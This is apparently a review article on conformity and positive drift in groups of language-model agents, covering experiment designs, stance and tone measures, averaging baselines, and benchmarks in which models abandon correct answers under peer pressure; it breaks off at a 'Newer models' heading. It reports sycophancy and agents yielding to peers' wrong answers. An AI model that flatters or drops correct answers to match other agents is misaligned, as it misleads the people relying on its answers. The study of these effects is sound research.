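# Conformity and positive drift in groups of language-model agents

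## What these experiments look like and what they measure

A language-model agent is a running instance of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that reads messages from others and writes its own. Engineers put several agents into one conversation so that the agents can check each other's answers, and social scientists do it to simulate public debate. In both settings, researchers have reported that the agents often end up agreeing and sounding friendlier than they did at the start, even when instructed to act as opponents.

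A report of that kind can describe different events. The agents' positions may have moved closer together, or the whole group may have moved toward one answer. Some agents may have conformed, which means they changed their stated answers because peers held different ones, beyond any change that the peers' arguments or a second look at the question would have caused. The messages may also have become warmer while nobody changed position. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter whoever it addresses, is one suspected cause. An experiment that measures one of these events is weak evidence about the others.

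### A typical run

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) use a fairly standard design. They start ten agents from the same model, give each a persona (a character or position assigned in its instructions), and ask them whether governments should subsidise electric vehicles. One agent is a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, and another is an enthusiastic early buyer.

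The discussion then runs for twenty rounds. In each round, every agent reads the statements it can see from the previous round and writes one in response. It also separately answers a questionnaire, which gives its stance, the position it states on the question, as a number between −1 and +1. In the basic version, every agent reads all the statements. In another version, each agent names the peers it takes seriously and reads only their statements.

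The same team also runs a no-discussion control, in which the agents answer the questionnaire repeatedly without seeing any peer's message. An agent's answers may drift over twenty rounds even without peers, and without the control that drift would be mistaken for social influence. The researchers acknowledge that agents in the control don't write messages either, so if stances change only under discussion, the cause could be reading peers' messages or composing arguments.

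Other teams change one part or another:

- Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, let two agents talk for five rounds. After each step they ask both for their opinion and keep the query out of the agents' memory, so that the measurement cannot influence the rest of the conversation.
- Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, forms committees of two or three and tells the agents at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Some committees contain copies of one model (self-play), others different models (mixed-play).
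- Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, place three agents in a ring where each reads only the one before it. Their question, a medical diagnosis, has a correct answer.

The pattern of links that fixes which agents can read which is the topology of the group.

### Convergence, directional drift and tone drift

Suppose four agents state their stances on a scale from −3 (fully against) to +3 (fully for), and start at −2, −1, +1 and +2. Their average is 0. Their dispersion, the standard deviation of the stances, is 1.58. Three possible endings:

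| Final stances | Average | Dispersion | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Convergence without directional drift |
| −1, 0, +2, +3 | +1 | 1.58 | Directional drift without convergence |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 0 | Both |

Convergence is a fall in dispersion, wherever the group ends up. Directional drift is a shift in the group's average stance toward one side, whether or not the agents move closer together. In the middle row, every agent has moved one step toward "for" and the two most extreme agents are as far apart as before, so the group has drifted without converging. Some studies report the average distance between an agent's first and last stance. This is 1.5 in both the top and bottom rows, so it can't be used to distinguish a group that met in the middle from one that gathered on one side.

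These numbers don't measure tone. The four agents could reach 0 by trading insults or compliments, and they could keep their opening positions for twenty rounds while complimenting each other more and more. Tone drift, a change in how positive or warm the messages sound, has to be measured separately.

Dispersion can also fall because the scale has an end. If the drift in the middle row continued, the agent at +3 could not move any higher while the other three caught up, and the result would look like convergence. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, avoided this problem by using questions whose answers lie well inside a 0–100 scale, such as what percentage of the Earth is covered by water (about 71%). To reach that value, a group that starts at 15 has to move up and a group that starts at 90 has to move down, and the end of a scale cannot produce both movements.

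### The measuring instruments

**Forced choices.** The simplest way to get an agent's stance is to make it pick from a fixed list of options. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements. It defends the format as consistent and practical for collecting millions of responses, but concedes that it misses much of what an open answer would contain. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that models' answers to the same test changed when they could reply in free text. Forced choices are also coarse, so a tally of chosen options can miss a drop in how strongly a model agrees with its own reasoning. In Qian's debates, one model kept its chosen option almost without exception under criticism, but its endorsement of its earlier reasoning slipped from "completely agree" to "mostly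 agree" in 46 of 55 cases.

**Questionnaires with reverse-worded items.** Some models tend to agree with any statement they are given. Brockers and colleagues check for this by asking each question in two opposite wordings, such as "Abortions should be legal" and "Abortions should not be legal". On some topics, one of their six models, DolphinMixtral, moved toward agreement with both. A questionnaire can build the same check into a single score if half the items favour each side and the researcher reverses the scores for one half before averaging. On the six-item form of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, an agent that answers "strongly agree" six times scores 0.

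That fixes one problem but creates a smaller one. A group that lapsed into agreeing with every item would score 0, the same as a group that had converged on moderate views. Only the item-by-item answers can distinguish them.

A questionnaire may also miss what happens in the conversation. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) separates the agent's direct rating of a proposition from its stance in the dialogue, because an agent can accept a particular argument without changing its overall position to the same degree.

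**Judge models.** A second language model reads the messages and scores them. This works on any transcript and does not interrupt the agents, but the judge may respond to how agreeable a message sounds. Qian's study measured the same debates in several ways and shows how far that can diverge from the agent's position. Agents labelled 70.7–96.3% of their replies as strong agreement with the peer's argument under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. A judge that saw neither the labels nor the instructions assigned the same label in 81.8–92.2% of cases, so the agreement was present in the text. But when Qian compared each agent's first and last answer to the question, the chosen option was the same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. Someone with only the judge's scores could easily have concluded that friendly instructions bring positions together.

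Some of the judge's errors also overstated agreement. It classified 19.1–27.7% of the replies that agents had labelled "leaning agree" as "strongly agree".

**Word-list sentiment scores.** A sentiment lexicon assigns a fixed value to each emotionally loaded word, and the program adds up the values in a message. The total is a reasonable first measure of tone, although a list that ignores context will misread "not good". It is a poor measure of stance. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but negative about Trump. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) points out that "Romney will be a terrible president" is a negative sentence whose writer probably favours Obama. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label the same tweets for both properties and found that knowing the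 sentiment helped to predict the stance but was not enough to identify it. Researchers have still used sentiment as a substitute for stance. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) lists several cases, including a study that used the AFINN-111 word list to infer opinions on Brexit.

Some papers on language-model agents use "sentiment" to mean a stance score. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, call their method sentiment analysis, although their judge model rates each message from "against" to "for". *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also labels its opinion values "sentiment". A fall in the spread of these scores is evidence that the agents' stances converged, but it doesn't show whether the agents became nicer to each other.

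**Similarity of text embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with related content get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by cosine similarity, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Embeddings mostly capture topic, so two agents' statements can be highly similar even when the agents disagree. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, used a popular embedding model to compare the similarity scores of agreeing and opposing pairs of arguments from a debate website. The two sets of scores were almost indistinguishable, with a statistical divergence of 0.004. The divergence rose to 0.44 after the team retrained the model to distinguish pro from con. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a case with a different embedding model, in which two nearly identical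 sentences about a grants programme had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had pairs of agents debate 362 contentious topics. Reza reports an average "Final Stance Convergence" of 0.88 after three rounds and takes it as evidence of a strong pull toward consensus. The figure is a cosine similarity, and it is hard to interpret because Reza gives no score for two flatly opposed statements on the same topic. In the three debates that Reza describes in detail, similarity was already between 0.72 and 0.86 after the first round. Any rise after that is more informative than the final level, though agents could also produce a rise merely by picking up each other's vocabulary.

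**Next-token probabilities.** Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write. A researcher can ask for a rating and read the probabilities of the possible answers rather than the answer itself. Brockers and colleagues average the five ratings from −2 to +2, weighted by these probabilities. This score detects shifts that a forced choice would hide. For example, a model that puts 60% on +1, 30% on 0 and 10% on −1 scores 0.5. If a discussion moves ten percentage points from +1 to 0, the score falls to 0.4, even though +1 is still the most likely written answer.

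However, the first token may not match what the model goes on to write. The model may open with "Sure", for example, or decline to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the first-token reading and the written answer differed on 66.2% of opinion questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small, older model. The figure was 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version, so the problem may be milder in current models, but it is still worth checking the written answers too. Qian ran into a different limit. Once an agent had stated its choice, the probability of that option was so close to 100% that any change was hard to detect.

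### The averaging baseline

To decide whether a group's behaviour is surprising, researchers need an idea of what ordinary mutual influence would do. The usual baseline is a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In DeGroot averaging, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

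Here $x_j(t)$ is agent j's opinion in round t, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent i gives it. Each agent's weights are zero or positive and add up to 1.

Take two agents. A starts at −2 and gives 80% of the weight to itself and 20% to B. B starts at +1 and gives 60% to itself and 40% to A. After one round:

- A = 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (+1) = −1.4
- B = 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (+1) = −0.2

The gap has shrunk from 3 to 1.2. It keeps shrinking by the same factor every round, to 0.48 and then 0.19, and both agents approach −1. That is a weighted average of their starting opinions, with two thirds of the weight on A's and one third on B's, because B listens to A twice as much as A listens to B. In the model, larger groups also end up agreeing on a weighted average of their starting opinions, provided that influence can travel from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives its own opinion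 some weight.

In this example the group's average moved from −0.5 to −1. Averaging alone can therefore make a group drift in one direction when some agents have more influence than others, so drift by itself does not show that the model behind the agents favours one side.

In the Friedkin-Johnsen variant, each agent mixes the DeGroot average with its first opinion in every round. If the two have equal weight, A and B settle at about −1.6 and +0.25 and never agree.

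In both models, no agent can become more extreme than the most extreme starting opinion because, as Pokharel and Dantu note, an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. Experiments can test whether groups exceed this limit. Among the four-agent endings above, −1, 0, +2, +3 exceeds it, since no agent started beyond +2. Real groups also exceeded it in Pokharel and Dantu's diagnosis task, where agents built on Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly became more confident in the correct disease than any of them had been at the start. Groups of gpt-oss-20b behaved much more like plain averagers.

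## Do agents that start opposed end up agreeing?

Agents that start opposed often end up agreeing, but the rate differs widely between models, and several teams have found that groups split when agents mostly read peers who share their view. DeGroot averaging predicts agreement whenever influence can travel between all the agents, so convergence alone is not surprising. It is harder to show that the agents changed their views because of what they read from each other rather than because they stopped playing their assigned characters.

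### Early role-playing experiments

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first experiments of this kind. Ten agents built on GPT-3.5 played characters with a name, an occupation, a political leaning and an initial belief. In each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet, the other read it and reacted, and a separate model converted the reaction into a stance between −2 and +2. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a government conspiracy, had a correct answer. Two agents started at each of the five whole-number stances, so the initial average was 0 and the initial dispersion was 1.49.

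By the end, the agents had converged. The dispersion had fallen to 0.60 when they discussed a false statement and to 0.66 when they discussed a true one. The average had also drifted toward the truth, to −1.33 for false statements and +0.52 for true ones. The team saw similar trends with GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna-33B, and with groups of twenty.

Much of this movement may have had little to do with the peers. In a no-discussion control, agents kept their personas and gave ten separate opinions without reading any tweets, and those opinions also tended toward the correct answer. In another run, all ten agents started at +2 on the claim that global warming is a hoax, and the group ended at −1.3. No averaging model can produce that result, because the average of ten stances of +2 is +2. The shift must have come from the language model itself.

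The effect was weaker in the reverse case, where all ten agents started by firmly denying that global warming is real and the group moved only from −2 to −1.2. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to refute false statements more than to endorse true ones, but they did not test this. They also point out that questions with a known answer can't show how agents would handle a dispute over policy or values.

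### Convergence in wording

The debates in Reza's *The Social Laboratory* covered such disputes. The agents' average similarity score was 0.88 after three rounds and 0.892 when Reza extended the debates to seven. However, the agents may not have disagreed to begin with. Both were copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. Reza told one to be an "evidence-driven analyst" and the other a "values-focused ethicist". These are styles of arguing that don't assign a side, so both agents could, for example, oppose the death penalty from the first message.

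Even a high score is weak evidence of agreement without a baseline for opposed statements. In one debate that Reza presents as an example of polarisation, about whether film critics judge films by ideology, the agents' statements became less similar and more biased, but the final score was still 0.77.

At the other extreme, a debate about abolishing the American airport security agency rose from 0.715 after the first round to 1.000 after the third, so the two final statements must have been almost interchangeable. That debate converged, but we can't tell from the average how many of the other 361 did the same.

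Reza's second experiment is more informative because it compares two conditions on the same scale. Two copies of gpt-oss-20B, both told to be contrarian, debated 100 topics for five rounds. With a neutral moderator, many debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With a moderator told to build consensus, fewer debates ended below 0.7 and most scores clustered between 0.8 and 0.95. The consensus-building moderator clearly brought the final statements closer together, although some of the effect may come from both agents borrowing its phrases. The low scores under the neutral moderator count against Reza's claim of an innate tendency toward consensus, since the contrarian instructions apparently worked fairly well when the moderator didn't push the agents to agree.

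*Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) measured shared wording directly in 7,500 simulated discussions. In each, two, three or five different models proposed short thematic labels for an online comment, then revised them over one to five rounds. The models had no assigned personas or opposing positions. In one discussion, the first labels included "Misguided Compassion" and "Criticizing Enabling Culture", and all five models ended on "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique".

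The team scored overlap with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order (1 means identical). In groups of five with a formal instruction to produce a "qualitative code", the average final overlap was 0.62 in one-round discussions and 0.72 in four-round ones. When the instruction asked instead for a social scientist's perspective, the figures were 0.28 and 0.32. Changing the instruction therefore affected overlap far more than adding three rounds of discussion.

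Parfenova and colleagues also argue that the labels converged in meaning. Their estimate of the number of independent directions in which the labels' embeddings varied fell from 7.66 to 0.42 in groups of five and from 7.94 to 0.64 in groups of three. In pairs it barely changed, from 13.55 to 13.11, and average cosine similarity rose only marginally in all three settings. The estimates below 1 are strange for a varied set of labels and probably mean that many labels had become near-copies of each other. The procedure encourages this, because its last step is for every agent to write a final synthesis of the shared history.

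*Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) found that agents working together on tasks such as summarisation and question answering often reached consensus within the first two turns. These agents had no reason to resist agreement, so the result is weak evidence about agents that start opposed.

### Two copies with opposed personas

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, did start with opponents. They gave two copies of the same model a choice between options A and B, with personas that favoured opposite options. The scenarios came from five datasets:

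- everyday choices that pit opposing traits against each other, such as acting on impulse or planning
- management decisions in which reaching a goal would harm other people
- choices that would increase the model's own wealth
- choices about cooperating with another copy of itself
- international survey questions on which two countries disagree

Each agent first answered alone, and the two then exchanged messages for ten rounds. Both replied at the same time, and each message ended with the letter A or B. The researchers removed the letter before passing the message on, so the partner saw only the arguments.

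Each agent was instructed to consider the other's reasoning carefully and to keep its position if the arguments were unconvincing. The instructions also described revising a position in response to strong arguments as "natural and good", and many of the personas "currently lean" toward an option. The experiment therefore measures how open-minded opponents behave, and agents instructed to defend a side might behave differently.

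The team tested three open models and, for the stated answers only, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. These are averages over the datasets:

| Model | Pairs that disagreed at the start | Of those, pairs that disagreed at the end | Changes of answer per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 42.5% | 18.4% | 2.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6% | 25.1% | 1.25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.7% | 22.3% | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 69.2% | 60.9% | 0.26 |

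Simhi and colleagues analysed only conversations in which the two agents disagreed before reading each other's messages. This excluded more than half of the scenarios for Ministral and Qwen, where the personas failed to produce such a disagreement. For every model except Gemma, roughly three quarters or more of the remaining pairs ended in agreement. Most Gemma pairs still disagreed after ten rounds under the same instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents converge whatever their persona. Gemma's agreement rate also varied a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

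These pairs were selected because they started in disagreement, so they could only keep disagreeing or move to agreement. With two options, even agents that answered at random would agree half the time. A shared tendency toward one answer could raise that figure without either agent influencing the other. Suppose the personas wear off and each agent independently gives the model's usual answer 90% of the time. The two would then match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, which is also the share of Ministral pairs that ended in agreement. A no-discussion control could distinguish this effect from persuasion, but Simhi and colleagues report none. The control used by Chuang and colleagues is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

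Ministral's answers raise another problem. In 48.3% of its conversations, both agents changed their answer in the same round at least once. If they disagreed beforehand, they simply swapped sides. The agents' letter answers also did not always match their arguments. In one conversation the team reproduces, the agents discuss whether the model should charge nothing (A) or at least $200 an hour (B) for solving world hunger. The agent whose persona should resist gaining resources argues for the fee in its first message but answers A. In the next round, its partner also argues for the fee and answers A. Two rounds later, both argue for the fee and answer B. Counting only the letters makes this look like a disagreement resolved by discussion, although both agents argued for the fee from the start. The team doesn't report how common such mismatches are.

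### A Markov model of agreement

Simhi and colleagues describe the rise in agreement with a two-state Markov model, in which a pair's next state depends only on its current one. The two states are agreement and disagreement. Let a be the probability that an agreeing pair disagrees on the next turn, and b the probability that a disagreeing pair agrees on the next turn. If p(t) is the share of pairs that agree at turn t, then

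$$p(t+1) = (1-a)\,p(t) + b\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)$$

The first term counts the pairs that agreed and still do, and the second counts those that have just come to agree. When every pair starts in disagreement, p(0) is 0 and the solution is

$$p(t) = \pi\,(1-\lambda^t), \qquad \pi = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad \lambda = 1-a-b$$

Here π is the long-run share of agreeing pairs, and λ is the fraction of the distance to π that remains after each turn.

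For example, if a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, then π = 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 and λ = 0.75. The share of pairs that agree is 20% after one turn, 35% after two, 61% after five and 75% after ten. The share approaches 80%, but individual pairs keep changing. On each turn, 5% of the agreeing pairs stop agreeing and 20% of the disagreeing pairs start to agree. At 80% agreement, each of these changes involves 4% of all pairs, so the share stays constant.

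The team estimated a and b from the conversations for each model and dataset, then compared the predicted curve with the actual share of agreeing pairs at each turn. The average error was 7.06 percentage points, against 12.22 for a prediction that uses one constant rate. A more complicated version that also takes the turn before into account reduced the error only a little, to 6.26.

This is a reasonable fit, but the formula can also fit a group that doesn't converge much. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.05, only 37% of the pairs would agree after ten turns, close to the 39% of Gemma pairs that did. These values of a and b imply that 71% would agree in the long run, but it would take dozens of turns to get near that share, and no one has checked whether real conversations would follow the curve that far.

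The fit also doesn't show that every pair has the same chance of coming to agree, because a mix of pairs that agree quickly and pairs that never do would also produce a curve that rises and then levels off. The Gemma results suggest such a mix. When the team grouped the agents by how their internal measure of agreement changed, it often found two groups for Gemma, and the measure hardly changed in the larger one.

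### Agreement inside the model

That internal measure comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Simhi and colleagues took the activations at the point where an agent writes its letter and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the letter would match the partner's previous one. The classifier gives every turn a score.

In individual conversations the score was too erratic to follow, reversing direction at more than half of the turns on average, even when the agent's stated answer never changed. Averaged over many conversations, the scores matched the rise in stated agreement in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

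The team then asked whether the internal shift comes before or after an agent changes its answer. They compared the scores of agents that had switched to their partner's answer with those of pairs that had agreed from the start. The two sets were still distinguishable three turns after the switch, although the difference shrank over time. The agents therefore switched answers before their activations looked like those of pairs that had agreed from the start.

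An agent that has just switched still has its own earlier objections in the conversation it is reading, unlike an agent that agreed from the start. That difference in the text could explain the difference in activations, so the activations do not establish that the agents gave in without being convinced. The team also did not test whether the internal measure has any causal effect on what an agent writes.

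Simhi and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt in the messages. They found that Qwen and Gemma used more hedging phrases in the three turns after a switch. But their list of hedges includes "convinced me" and "updating my position", which express a change of mind and would be expected after one.

### Groups that split

Some agent groups have polarised and others have fragmented, rather than moving toward one position. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) explains that, in research on opinion dynamics, polarisation means that opinions gather around two opposing poles, and fragmentation means that they form more than two clusters.

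Prompting can preserve disagreement, at least when it tells agents to ignore each other's arguments. In the clearest example, Chuang and colleagues kept the model, topics and random pairing the same, but told some agents to believe only information that supports their beliefs and to dismiss everything else. For true statements, the final dispersion was 1.52 with this instruction, about where it had started, compared with 0.66 without it. For false statements, it was 1.24 with the instruction and 0.60 without it. A milder instruction, which only made agents less likely to believe contrary information, gave values in between.

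Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, had 50 agents built on GPT-4o-mini talk for 30 simulated days in a network where each agent could read only its neighbours. A recommendation rule, modelled on social media feeds, further limited each agent to neighbours whose stance was within 2 points of its own on a scale from −2 to +2, so an agent at +2 never read anyone below 0.

The team tried three kinds of network. A small-world network has tight clusters with short paths between them, a scale-free network has a few hubs with many links, and a random network has neither clusters nor hubs. Large echo chambers, in which neighbours hold similar views but the group as a whole is divided, appeared in the small-world and scale-free networks but not in the random one.

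Agents in such groups can agree closely with their neighbours. Suppose four agents start at −2, −1, +1 and +2, and the two negative agents read only each other, as do the two positive ones. If each agent moves to the average of its pair, the stances become −1.5, −1.5, +1.5 and +1.5. Neighbours now agree completely, but the dispersion across the group has only fallen from 1.58 to 1.5. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, the spread of stances increased in the clustered networks, so the agents did more than move to the average of their neighbours' stances.

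A later team reproduced most of these results in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026). The variance of the stances rose by 0.520 in the small-world network and 0.590 in the scale-free one, compared with 0.584 for both in the original. But disagreement between neighbours in the small-world network, which had fallen by 0.185 in the original, rose slightly, by 0.023. The evidence that the whole group becomes more divided is therefore stronger than the evidence that neighbours come to disagree less.

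The recommendation rule doesn't explain the entire result. Wang and colleagues found that echo chambers remained when they switched the rule off, and that random networks didn't produce large ones even with it on, so the links must also have contributed. Yazici and colleagues also varied the links, but measured how quickly consensus forms.

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, simulated thousands of agents that discussed politics and formed a social network by choosing their own contacts. The agents connected with similar agents, and the population polarised. The team attributes this polarisation partly to echo chambers.

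Hashemi and Macy's *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* analysed 7 million posts and interactions by 32,000 agents over a year on Chirper.ai, a social media platform whose users are language models. It found social influence and homophily, the tendency of similar agents to connect. These findings make the mechanism plausible in a less controlled setting, but homophily can occur without polarisation, for example when agents connect because they write about the same subject.

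The experiments that found consensus and those that found division differ in many ways, including the model, the topic and the size of the group. But in most of the divided groups, agents either rarely read the other side or were instructed to dismiss it. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also lists selective exposure among the causes of echo chambers in such simulations, along with network structure, memory and which users are active. In a two-agent debate, every message an agent receives comes from its opponent. If agents tend to move toward what they read, this tendency would produce agreement in a pair and separate camps in a clustered network. It doesn't explain the results for Gemma, whose agents read an opponent's arguments in every round and mostly kept their answers.

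## Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

An agent can switch to a peer's answer without conforming, either because the peers' arguments persuaded it or because it took a second look at the question. It may also give a different answer at random, since language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Conformity and these other causes can look the same in a transcript, so researchers have to compare runs that differ in one respect to distinguish them.

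| Possible cause | Comparison that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Ask the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation |
| Second thoughts | Show the agent its own earlier answer and ask again, without peers |
| Yielding to peers' answers | Ask again in the same words, but add the peers' answers without their reasons |
| Persuasion | Add the peers' reasons as well |

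Conformity can be measured as how much more an agent moves toward its peers' answers when it sees them than when it is asked again without seeing them. If the agent moves only after reading its peers' reasons, persuasion is the more likely explanation.

The wording of a repeated prompt affects how often a model changes its answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o its earlier answers to 198 difficult science questions. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. If only the run with peers contained the word "reconsider", the effect of that word would look like social influence.

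### Separating second thoughts from yielding

The main experiment of Hao and colleagues puts three of these comparisons side by side. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, without seeing each other's answers. The team kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 cases (five agents per question). Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, all starting from the same first answer:

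- In the self-reflection run, it saw only its own earlier answer.
- In the stance-only run, it also saw the four peers' answers.
- In the full-reasoning run, it saw the peers' answers and their reasoning.

All three prompts told the agent to reconsider. Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases without peers, 46.8% with the peers' answers and 50.6% with the reasoning added. The team sorted the cases by comparing the three runs:

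| What the agent did | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer without peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer without peers, but adopted a peer's answer in the stance-only run ("strict conformity") | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both of those runs, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

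The paper reports a strict-conformity rate of 29.3%. This is higher than the share in the table because the paper divides the 960 cases by only the 3,277 in which the agent kept its answer without peers. Neither the 37.0% nor the 29.3% is a share of answer changes. Agents changed their answers 2,436 times in the stance-only run. In 55.1% of these changes, the agent had also changed its answer without peers, though not always to the same one. Another 39.4% met the definition of strict conformity, and in the rest the agent moved to an answer that no peer had given.

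Strict conformity probably still includes some random changes, because each agent went through each run only once, and one that kept its answer without peers might have changed it on another try. In the paper's totals, there were 1,094 cases where the agent changed its answer in the stance-only run but not without peers, and 581 where it did the reverse. If peers had no effect, these two numbers should be about equal. The difference shows that peers did have an effect, but they may have caused far fewer than 960 changes. It is hard to say how many, because in some of the 581 cases the agent may have kept its answer because a peer agreed with it.

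A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that peers influence an agent's answers. The team chose 250 questions on which an agent had given a wrong answer and kept it when it saw no peers' answers. They then showed the agent made-up answers from four peers. When none of the four was correct, the agent reached the correct answer in 5.6% of cases. This rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The questions and the agent's first answers were the same in every condition, so the peers' answers must have made the difference.

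The balance between second thoughts and yielding to peers depends heavily on the model. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in 11.9% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74.1%. The paper's counts imply strict-conformity rates of about 22% and 39%, respectively. Qwen3-Plus changed its answer less often when it saw its peers' answers (47.8%) than when it didn't.

### Models that abandon correct answers

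Most tests of conformity in language models imitate an experiment the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials, a figure that *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses as a human baseline.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark of this kind, called BenchForm, from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning problems. A model first answers alone, and then again after reading the answers of six scripted peers. The conformity rate is the share of its correct answers that become wrong:

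$$CR = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly alone but wrongly with peers}}{\text{questions answered correctly alone}}$$

When all six peers gave a wrong answer, the conformity rate was 10.0% for Llama-3.1-405B, 14.7% for Llama-3-70B, 24.4% for GPT-4o, 28.9% for Qwen2-72B and 39.7% for Gemma-2-27B. It was 95.3% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B. When the peers first answered several other questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer to the last one, the average over the five large models rose from 23.5% to 31.3%.

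The benchmark's highest average, 47.2%, measures distrust of peers rather than yielding to them. It comes from a version in which the peers were wrong on the earlier questions but correct on the last one, so a model that gets the last question wrong has rejected its peers' answer.

BenchForm has no run in which the model answers again without peers, so its conformity rates also include changes that would have happened anyway. Asking the models for their reasons doesn't solve this. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases counted as conformity. Llama-3-70B reported peer influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. The gap is so large that it probably reflects how readily each model reports influence more than how often peers influenced it.

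Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied real debates rather than responses to scripted peers. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and compared each group's majority answer before and after two rounds of debate. On a common-sense test, accuracy fell in all ten combinations of models, although some drops were under one percentage point. Results on the other two tests were mixed. On MMLU, an older academic test, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.0% in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, but rose from 57.8% to 63.4% in a group with one agent of each model.

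Agents changed from a correct to an incorrect answer more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to do so when no peer shared their answer. The team suspected sycophancy, so they told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the number of harmful changes. The experiment can't show whether the agents yielded to their peers, were persuaded by them or had second thoughts, because it included no run without peers and the agents always read each other's reasoning.

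Hao and colleagues found a different balance. Of their 960 strict-conformity cases, 349 were corrections, 295 were new errors and 316 were switches between wrong answers. This may be partly because their agents started out right in only 36.9% of cases, so they had many errors to correct. Suppose instead that 80 of 100 agents start out right. If 10% of them switch to a wrong answer and 30% of the other 20 switch to the right one, the group makes 8 new errors and 6 corrections. Accuracy falls, even though the agents that started out wrong are three times as likely to correct themselves as the others are to make an error.

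### Does it take a peer?

The peers in these tests both disagree with the model and show it a particular answer several times. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two using six small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). After a model had answered correctly, they inserted six lines that asserted a wrong answer, then asked again.

| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
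|---|---|
| Only a request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer | 66.5% |
| The same lines attributed to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same lines attributed to a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

A wrong answer with no speaker was therefore more effective than the same answer from six unnamed people. The rate was still 67.7% when Hu and Qu placed the wrong answer inside a corrupted log file. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the model assuming the unattributed lines come from the user, which would be closer to sycophancy. For small models, much of what looks like yielding to a group may therefore be a reaction to repeated text. Nobody has run this control on the largest current models.

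### Newer models

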